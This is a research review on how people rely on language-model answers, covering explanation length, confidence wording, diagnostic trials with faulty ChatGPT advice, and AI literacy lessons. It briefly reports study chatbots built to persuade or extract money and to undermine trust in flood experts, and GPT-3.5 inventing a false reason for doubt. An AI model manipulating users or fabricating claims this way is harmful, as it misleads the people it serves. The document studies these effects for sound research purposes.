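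Here $N_{\text{pos}}$ and $N_{\text{neg}}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is the confidence in a right answer and $C_j$ the confidence in a wrong one. $I$ is 1 if $C_i$ is higher and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence. If a reader gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two right answers, and 0.8 and 0.5 to two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The *discrimination gap* is the model's AUC minus the readers'.

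### Readers' confidence in default explanations

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The models explained their answers without any instruction about length or certainty, and 122 of the participants each judged 40 answers with their explanations. The table gives the results, and those for "matched wording", a method described below.

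| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

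With default explanations, readers were more confident in the right answer than the wrong one in only about 60% of pairs, compared with about 75% for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers' calibration error came mainly from overconfidence.

The calibration gap for GPT-4o mini, 0.024, is misleadingly small because the ECE ignores the direction of an error. The model was somewhat underconfident about its trivia answers. On a separate measure that counts only overconfidence, its readers scored 0.084 and the model scored 0.008.

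The choice of questions may also make people seem to overestimate chatbots more than they do in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who had learned from experience to expect about 85% accuracy would look overconfident in the experiment. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

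### More words for the same answer

The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. After the model chose its answer, a second prompt had it explain that answer in one of nine styles. Each explanation opened with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

The explanations came in three lengths. Long explanations came from prompts with no length instruction and had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini. For short explanations, the prompts included an instruction to use as few words as possible, which reduced the medians to 34, 24 and 24 words, respectively. The shortest version only stated certainty, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median of nine words. The model's answer was already fixed, so a longer explanation could not make it more accurate.

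Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with only a statement of certainty. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. The Bayes factor was 25 for long against short explanations, and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements. But the extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, which favours no difference.

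Comparing long explanations with short ones tests the effect of length better than comparing short explanations with bare statements. A bare statement gives no reason for the answer, so a short explanation adds a reason as well as length.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. This cue makes sense with people, because someone who can explain an answer in detail usually knows more about it than someone who can't. It fails with a language model, which can write a hundred fluent words in support of almost any answer.

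### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The certainty of the wording also had a strong effect, with Bayes factors above 100 between "not sure" and "somewhat sure" and between "somewhat sure" and "sure". A developer could therefore use the wording to tell readers how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple rule for this, where $p$ is the model's confidence:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

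For GPT-3.5, $\theta_1$ was 0.65 and $\theta_2$ was 0.75, so the answer in the toy case, at 0.46, would have come with the words "I am not sure".

With matched wording, the calibration gap narrowed by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2, while readers of GPT-4o mini's answers ended up better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap narrowed by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini.

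These figures are probably somewhat too high. No participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Instead, the researchers showed each person a mixture of wordings and afterwards kept only the estimates where the wording fit the rule. They also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on those same estimates. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the rule closed a little under 40% of each gap, which is still a useful improvement for such an easy change. A further experiment with 81 people and differently worded prompts gave similar results to the main one.

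Asking a model to sound unsure can lead it to make false statements. In one of the questions, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answers that they then have the same velocity. When the prompt asked it to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A separate notice of the model's confidence would avoid this, since the model wouldn't have to invent a reason for doubt.

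Better-judged confidence also didn't lead to better decisions. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. A tenant who reads that the housing assistant isn't sure about a deadline still needs to be able to ask a caseworker.

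### Old models, inexpert readers and no sources

Companies have long since replaced the three models in these experiments. Newer models are right more often, so high confidence in them is more often justified. It is less clear whether the confidence these models state is a better guide to their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions, and found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. A developer who wants to match a model's wording to its confidence should therefore first check how well calibrated that model is.

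The participants' lack of expertise is a more serious limitation, because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUC of 0.600, versus 0.579 for the others), but self-ratings are a weak measure of expertise.

Steyvers and colleagues also told participants not to look up the trivia answers, whereas chatbot users can search the web. This difference may matter less than it seems. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave people both a chatbot and web search, and found that they still relied on the chatbot. Whether they checked an answer depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer's properties. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants could read the source document, but adding a language model's explanation still increased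 their reliance on the AI's answers.

An older experiment shows that more text doesn't always make people more credulous. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether difficult claims were true. Some read a short paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and explained it. Others read ten passages from Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each, without a verdict. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanations were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages and 49% for those with no help. The passages were far longer than the explanations but did not argue for a single conclusion. They also took more time to use, about two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

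### Later experiments on length and format

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 of GPT-5's answers to reasoning questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven of them had the wrong conclusion. By the study's estimates, participants rejected a wrong answer 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long.

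This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The researchers sorted different answers by word count instead of writing short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so each length group contained only two or three wrong answers on average. One unusually easy question could have produced the peak in the middle. The errors were also unusual. The researchers had changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch without knowing the subject.

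A larger experiment suggests that the format of an explanation can matter much more than its length. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

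| Format | Average length | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis only** | 63 words | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| **List of five** | 209 words | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 189 words | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses than when it came as step-by-step reasoning, though the two formats differed by only 20 words. The step-by-step reasoning was three times as long as the bare diagnosis, but radiologists were no more likely to follow a mistake in it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gave radiologists something to check, while the list made them less likely to think of a diagnosis that wasn't on it.

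Part of the difference may come from GPT-4's accuracy. Its diagnosis was right for 80% of the patients when it reasoned step by step, but its first choice was right for only 65% when it wrote a list. The radiologists in each group therefore saw different mistakes, and those in the step-by-step group saw only four. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. The experiment is good evidence that length alone doesn't determine reliance, but it doesn't establish which format is best.

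People without a radiologist's training may also get less from step-by-step reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates answers to maths and science problems that were too hard for most of them. Half the answers were wrong. Without an explanation, participants accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning increases acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but these figures show an increase only for right answers.

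In their better-supported finding, participants who saw explanations arguing both for and against the answer accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. Those who saw explanations arguing only in favour accepted 74% and 58%. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, two-sided explanations contain more argument than one-sided ones, and here they seem to have made people more critical.

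In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of AI explanations while keeping their word counts similar. Their 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The extra reliance seems to have come at least as much from wrong predictions as from right ones, and accuracy didn't change. Extremely persuasive language did not increase reliance further. As in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, having an explanation made a difference.

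*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) appears to contradict the effect of length. In the study, 407 people in the United Kingdom considered a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its tone was either warm or neutral, and some versions related the arguments to the participant's job or hobbies. On average, participants' confidence in the experts fell by 7 points out of 100. The length of the assistant's answers did not predict how far their confidence fell (a standardised effect of −0.064, p = 0.38).

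The two results are compatible. The personalised answers in this study were only about 21 words longer than the others (roughly 119 words against 98), whereas the long GPT-3.5 explanations in the earlier experiments were 81 words longer than the short ones. The extra words were also mostly references to the participant's background rather than information about flooding. Yazan and colleagues did not vary length independently of personalisation, so they can't separate the two effects. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) also found no significant effect of length on which products people chose, but its margin of error doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

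### Choosing a default length

On this evidence, users' confidence is a poor reason to make answers longer. If a company lengthens its chatbot's answers and users then report trusting them more, their trust in wrong answers may have risen as much as their trust in right ones. To find out, the company would need to measure how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

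Default answers may already be too long for this purpose because, as Steyvers and colleagues point out, the raters who help train models tend to prefer longer explanations.

The shortest answer is also a risky default, since Phare found that many models are more likely to go along with a false premise when told to be brief. A sensible default would leave room to correct the question and state any important condition, and would add more explanation only when the user asks. Friedman and colleagues also recommend limiting length unless the user requests detail, though they have too little data to establish what the limit should be. Beyond setting this default, a designer would probably do more good by changing what the explanation contains, for example by including the best argument against the answer.

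None of these experiments let readers choose the length of an answer, as a verbosity setting does. Someone who asks for more detail may read it more carefully, or may just take it as confirmation. Comparing people who choose long answers with people who choose short ones wouldn't show which happens, because cautious people might already prefer long answers. Researchers could instead let half the participants choose a length and give each resulting answer to a partner who had no choice, so that both read the same text. They should include answers of several hundred words, which chatbots often write, because the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested would fit in a single paragraph.

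## Physicians who had 20 hours of AI training

Training is supposed to make users better at judging AI answers for themselves. A trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Qazi, Ali and colleagues described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They asked 44 doctors to diagnose written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in some cases, and they did clearly worse than the other half.

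The trial can't show whether training works, because every doctor in it had taken the course.

### The course, the cases and the scoring

The course covered what language models can do, how to word requests to them (*prompt engineering*) and how to evaluate their output critically. Participants needed hands-on practice in both prompting and evaluation, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's US registry entry. They also needed a medical degree and at least provisional registration in Pakistan, so newly qualified doctors could take part.

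The trial ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases and could use conventional resources as well as ChatGPT's advice. Twenty-two doctors, chosen at random, could see the advice unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six cases. They intended the errors to be subtle and clinically significant but detectable by a trained doctor, which makes the trial a fair test of what the doctors had learned.

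The researchers presumably had to prepare the advice in advance to insert the errors. If so, the doctors read a fixed text and couldn't ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, though such questions are one way a trained user might expose a mistake.

The researchers registered their scoring scheme before the trial in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, chose a leading diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point. The findings, the leading diagnosis and the next steps earned one point if they were partly right or reasonable and two if fully right. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice the doctor had seen, and the total was converted to a percentage.

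A doctor can therefore get the main answer wrong and still score quite well. For example, one who diagnoses pneumonia when the patient has a blood clot in the lung would earn points for listing the clot second and ordering the right scan.

### What the faulty advice did to the scores

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
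| **Diagnostic reasoning** | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| **Leading diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The scores for the leading diagnosis are easier to interpret. A reasonable choice could earn half marks, but the scores vary almost exactly as much as they would under all-or-nothing marking, so few answers can have received half marks. The doctors' leading diagnosis was therefore wrong in roughly a tenth of cases with unaltered advice and in nearly a quarter with the faulty set.

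The adjusted differences are larger than the raw ones, probably because the two groups were not quite alike. An adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that tries to compare similar doctors on similar cases. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with 22 doctors in each, one group can easily end up with more of the stronger diagnosticians. If the doctors who got faulty advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others when given the same advice, a true harm of 14.0 points would appear as a raw gap of 11.6. Adjustment can also shrink a difference, as it did in an earlier trial by the same researchers.

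Even the adjusted figure understates how much an error lowered the score of a doctor who read it. If the averages cover all six cases, as the registered plan implies, they include three in which both groups had the same advice. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the journal's publisher. If the errors affected only those participants, and only in the three altered cases, their average loss in those cases was about 14.0 / (0.5 × 0.7) = 40 points.

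That is a rough estimate. A doctor who noticed one error might have stopped trusting good advice in the other cases, which would spread the loss across all six. The result also depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers chose, because they altered only three cases.

The trial included 44 doctors instead of the planned 50, but this matters little for the main finding, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points and the whole interval for the reasoning score lies above that. A more serious doubt is how often doctors would encounter such errors in practice. A tool that gave misleading advice in half of all cases would probably not stay in use for long, and a doctor who sees a mistake only once a month might be less alert to it.

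### Why the result doesn't show that training fails

Patel draws the common conclusion in the healthcare newsletter *AI-Rx*: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." On this view, doctors know they should check, but a deeper tendency to trust machines stops them.

Patel also mistakenly describes the 14-point gap as a reduction "from AI exposure". Both groups in the trial had access to AI advice, so the gap measures the harm of faulty advice compared with unaltered advice.

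The conclusion about education fails for a similar reason. All 44 doctors had been trained, so the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with. If everyone in a drug trial takes the drug and some still fall ill, the drug may be useless or it may have kept many others well, and the trial can't show which. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise notes that the trial with the 44 doctors neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

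The evidence that bad advice does more harm when it comes from a machine is also weak. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. In another experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. This suggests that resistance to bad advice depends partly on knowledge of the subject, which an AI course doesn't teach.

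In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not make the doctors a reliable safeguard against ChatGPT's mistakes, even when they were free to ignore its advice. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch errors would need some other protection too, however useful the course turns out to be.

### A trial with four groups

To measure the effect of training, researchers would also need to study untrained doctors. They could randomly assign doctors to take the course or wait for it, and then randomly assign the doctors within each group to receive sound or faulty advice. Random assignment to the course matters because doctors who sign up for 20 hours of AI training may already differ from those who don't, such as in how much they like using AI.

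Let $T_s$ and $T_f$ be the average scores of trained doctors with sound and faulty advice, and $U_s$ and $U_f$ the same averages for untrained doctors. The protection that training gives is the difference between the two drops:

$$\text{protection} = (U_s - U_f) - (T_s - T_f)$$

Qazi and colleagues measured only $T_s - T_f$. The table below shows the trial's raw results, rounded, for trained doctors. The scores for untrained doctors are all invented to show how different the answer could be.

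| | Sound advice | Faulty advice in half the cases | Drop | Protection from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained doctors (real)** | 85 | 73 | 12 | |
| **Untrained, if training protects (invented)** | 83 | 59 | 24 | 12 |
| **Untrained, if training changes nothing (invented)** | 85 | 73 | 12 | 0 |
| **Untrained, if training increases reliance (invented)** | 78 | 74 | 4 | −8 |

All three invented results are consistent with what the researchers found. The course halved the loss if untrained doctors would have lost 24 points, and made no difference if they would have lost 12.

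Training may increase reliance on ChatGPT because people who learn to use it may then use it more often, so they gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong. Such a course could still be worth having. In the invented example, training raises the average score by 7 points when all the advice is sound and lowers it by 1 point when half of it is faulty. If the effect changes steadily between those two points, training raises the average score as long as fewer than about 44% of cases come with faulty advice. But the average score doesn't reflect how serious the mistakes are, and a hospital might reasonably refuse a small gain in ordinary cases if the extra mistakes were fatal.

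A trial like this needs more people because it compares two differences, and each is uncertain. With 22 doctors in each of the four groups, and scores that varied as much as they did in Pakistan, the estimate of protection would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A total of 88 doctors would usually be enough to detect a halving of the damage, but detecting a protection of 5 points would take roughly 470.

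The researchers could also add groups without AI advice, to find out whether faulty advice is worse than none, and compare different training courses. Sánchez suggests having doctors write down their own list of diagnoses before they consult the model, check any disagreement explicitly and practise regularly without AI, but nobody has yet established how these habits affect diagnosis. A later trial of accuracy signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians, so it can't show what effect the training has.

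### What trained doctors gain from a language model

The same researchers had already run a trial that shows how relying on AI can help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan worked through up to six cases between December 2024 and May 2025. Half could use GPT-4o along with conventional resources. The others had only conventional resources, such as textbooks and online medical databases, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Doctors*. The researchers later used the same scoring scheme for the trial with planted errors, as Akhtar (2025) set out in the registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*.

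Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, with an interval from 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case, so the gain didn't come from spending longer. GPT-4o also didn't save a significant amount of time.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so copying its answers would have raised their average score. But the doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases, according to the university LUMS. Qazi said that these cases involved red flags (warning signs of serious illness) and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. An ideal user would overrule the model in those cases and follow it in most of the others. Teaching doctors to do this is much harder than teaching general caution, which could make them reject good advice as well as bad.

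The preprint concludes that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education", and LUMS calls training in critical evaluation essential. Neither conclusion follows from this trial, for the same reason that Patel's doesn't follow from the other trial. All the doctors in this trial were trained, so the 27.5 points measure the benefit of having GPT-4o. Untrained doctors might have gained as much.

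*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American trial of 50 physicians, found that access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores. The median was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 20-hour course may explain some of the contrast with Pakistan, but these two trials can't show how much. Without AI, the American doctors scored 74%, compared with 42.6% in Pakistan, so they had much less to gain. The models and graders also differed.

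The two Pakistani trials are more alike, so they allow another rough comparison. Doctors given errors in half of their cases scored 73.3%, compared with 42.6% for doctors who had no model in the earlier trial. Something besides the errors clearly differed between the trials, because doctors with ordinary GPT-4o advice scored 84.9% in the later trial and 71.4% in the earlier one. Subtracting that 13.5-point gap still leaves the doctors with partly faulty advice about 17 points ahead. So even a quite unreliable model may have been better for these doctors than no model, on average, though not necessarily in the three cases with errors.

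### Telling over-reliance from ordinary mistakes

When a doctor and an AI system give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have followed the system or made the same mistake independently, since hard cases mislead both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to distinguish these two explanations.

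Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In some consultations, chosen at random, an assistant made by Medsys AI followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctor couldn't see. The doctors had a 30-minute introduction to the interface, far shorter than a 20-hour course.

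Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Doctors without it could not use any outside aids, so the gain over ordinary practice would probably be smaller. Medsys AI is among the study's listed affiliations.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% among doctors who could not see the suggestion. Seeing it therefore added about 17 percentage points, so the 55.8% figure alone overstates over-reliance. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the study is too small to rule that out. Still, the estimate is in the same direction as the Pakistani trial's, and in this study the assistant made the mistakes itself.

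*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' unaided and assisted answers in 736 case-responses. Physicians who were wrong at first adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time. Those who were right at first kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time when the advice was wrong.

When physicians judged that a citation supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they did not. But they also resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. This may be partly because physicians who already found an answer convincing judged its citation more generously. Even so, teaching doctors to look for a supporting source would not be enough. They would also have to learn to ask whether the source applies to the patient and what evidence points to a different diagnosis.

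## Short lessons compared with no lessons: pupils, consultants and online volunteers

Most studies of AI training outside medicine included a group that did not take the lesson, which the trials of AI-trained physicians lacked. The lessons lasted from four minutes to two hours, compared with 20 hours for the physicians, and the researchers tested people within two days. Some lessons explained how AI works and fails, some taught people to write better prompts, and one had pupils practise checking the AI's answers.

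### Practice in checking answers

A workshop in a French middle school produced the clearest change in behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not. Most were aged 13 to 15.

In the two-hour workshop, pupils learned how language models produce text, why the answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why they shouldn't accept an answer just because it reads well. They discussed common problems in chatbot answers as a class and then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a ready-made prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer. The pupils then tried the prompt, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or asked another question if needed.

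Two days later, these pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The untaught pupils had the same session. The problems were new to everyone, and each came on paper with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the details the chatbot needed. The other three were *underspecified*, meaning they left out something important and would probably get a vague or incomplete answer. Nobody told the pupils about this difference. For each problem, they used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged the chatbot's answer, asked follow-up questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

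Taught pupils accepted 51.5% of the underspecified prompts, compared with 66.7% for untaught pupils. After accepting one, taught pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untaught pupils. The second result is probably more useful, because outside an experiment pupils rarely have to accept or reject a prompt somebody else wrote, but they often get an answer that isn't good enough.

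The workshop also seems to have made pupils better at rewriting prompts. When untaught pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they kept it, whereas taught pupils' answers did not score lower when they did the same.

It is less certain that the taught pupils judged answers better. To protect the pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, so they couldn't compare a pupil's judgement with the answer on the screen. They had checked separately that the good prompts usually produced good answers and the underspecified ones poor answers. Taught pupils were more likely to call an answer correct after a good prompt than after an underspecified one, and this difference was larger than among untaught pupils. This is indirect evidence of better judgement, and it covers only the prompts that pupils accepted,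 which differed between the two groups.

Final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20 for taught pupils and 10.3 for the others (p = 0.04). This gain is uncertain because the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, rather than individual pupils. The study began with 162 pupils, probably only six or seven classes, so one class that was good at science could account for a gap of about one point. The statistical tests also treated pupils as if each had been assigned independently.

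Another problem is that 27 of the pupils who attended the workshop, roughly a quarter, missed the test. Clerc and colleagues attribute this to scheduling at the end of the school year, but if less motivated pupils were more likely to stay away, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The researchers also excluded 19 pupils who did not finish all six problems.

The untaught pupils did no other activity in place of the workshop. The taught pupils had just spent two hours criticising prompts, so when they were asked to accept or reject more prompts, they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. These weaknesses could easily explain the gain in scores, but they are less likely to explain the doubling of follow-up questions.

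The study doesn't measure over-reliance. A pupil could reject a vague prompt, ask two sensible follow-up questions and still believe an invented fact. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that neither the workshop nor their measures covered checking facts against other sources or deciding when not to use AI.

### Facts about how AI works and fails

An earlier experiment in Estonia measured over-reliance directly and had a less encouraging result. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The shorter text introduced ChatGPT and its uses, and took pupils just under a minute. The longer one took about four minutes. It also explained how ChatGPT predicts the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and listed ChatGPT's weaknesses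 with screenshots of real mistakes, including one where it confused an Estonian statesman with a wrestler.

Straight afterwards, the pupils tried eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, the pupils decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if not, picked one of four others.

Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% for the others, a statistically significant difference. Overall, their appropriate reliance was 57.2%, compared with 62.5% for the others.

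The paper's title is too strong for a study of 36 pupils. A 95% interval calculated from the reported averages runs from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. The lesson could have been quite effective, or harmful, without the study detecting it.

The test also gave pupils little chance to use what they had read. One tip was to ask ChatGPT the same question several times in different words, but pupils had only a screenshot to work from. They could have worked through the maths more carefully, but both groups took about 1.6 minutes on average to decide. When pupils rejected a wrong solution, they found the right answer only 22 times out of 69 (32%), which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options.

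The simplest explanation for the 18-point fall in acceptance of right solutions is that the screenshots of mistakes put pupils off ChatGPT in general. The pupils had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths and logic, but not how to recognise the puzzles it gets wrong, so they could only trust it less. Puppart and Aru thought this explanation fitted poorly, because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and the study is too small to show that the two falls differ.

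Ibrahim and colleagues suggest teaching people, in terms they can understand, how well to expect a model to perform. Most users learn little from being told that a model scores 85% on a standard test. More specific facts would help them decide which tasks to give a chatbot. But even if the pupils had known that ChatGPT would get half of these puzzles wrong, they would still have had to work out which answers were wrong.

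A more elaborate lesson about how AI works did change behaviour, but the change doesn't show better judgement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate model answers to questions, and choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. After each choice they see their score change and read a short explanation.

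The 274 participants, all adults in the United States, either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots, with no real money at stake. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured".

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among those who had played the game, although the 95% interval is wide, from 4% to 65%. A 42% reduction in odds is a smaller reduction in probability. In the video group, 32.4% of the people who encountered the chatbot with no cause agreed to pay it, and 42% lower odds would reduce that figure to about 22%.

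The game may have worked mainly by making players wary of persuasion in general, rather than by improving their understanding of AI. Players saw examples of manipulation, produced persuasive messages about losing weight, and learned how language models use emotional appeals, while the video group had nothing similar. A short lesson on sales tactics might have made people equally wary.

Players also rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70). Neither these ratings nor trust in AI, which fell by a similar amount in both groups, predicted who gave in to the chatbot. In the French school, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI also had almost no correlation with their final scores (r = 0.01). A company that must support its staff's AI literacy under EU law would therefore learn very little by asking them after a course how competent they feel.

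### Prompting skill

Many workplace courses concentrate on prompts. A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) suggests that this can backfire when the model isn't capable of the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiment, uses "frontier" to mean the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

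In one half of the experiment, 373 consultants advised a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials.

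The consultants worked with GPT-4 after some training, with GPT-4 alone, or without AI.

| | Training and GPT-4 | GPT-4 only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendation** | 60% | 70.6% | 84.5% |
| **Average time** | 26 minutes | 31 minutes | 38 minutes |
| **Coherence of the argument (out of 10)** | 7.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

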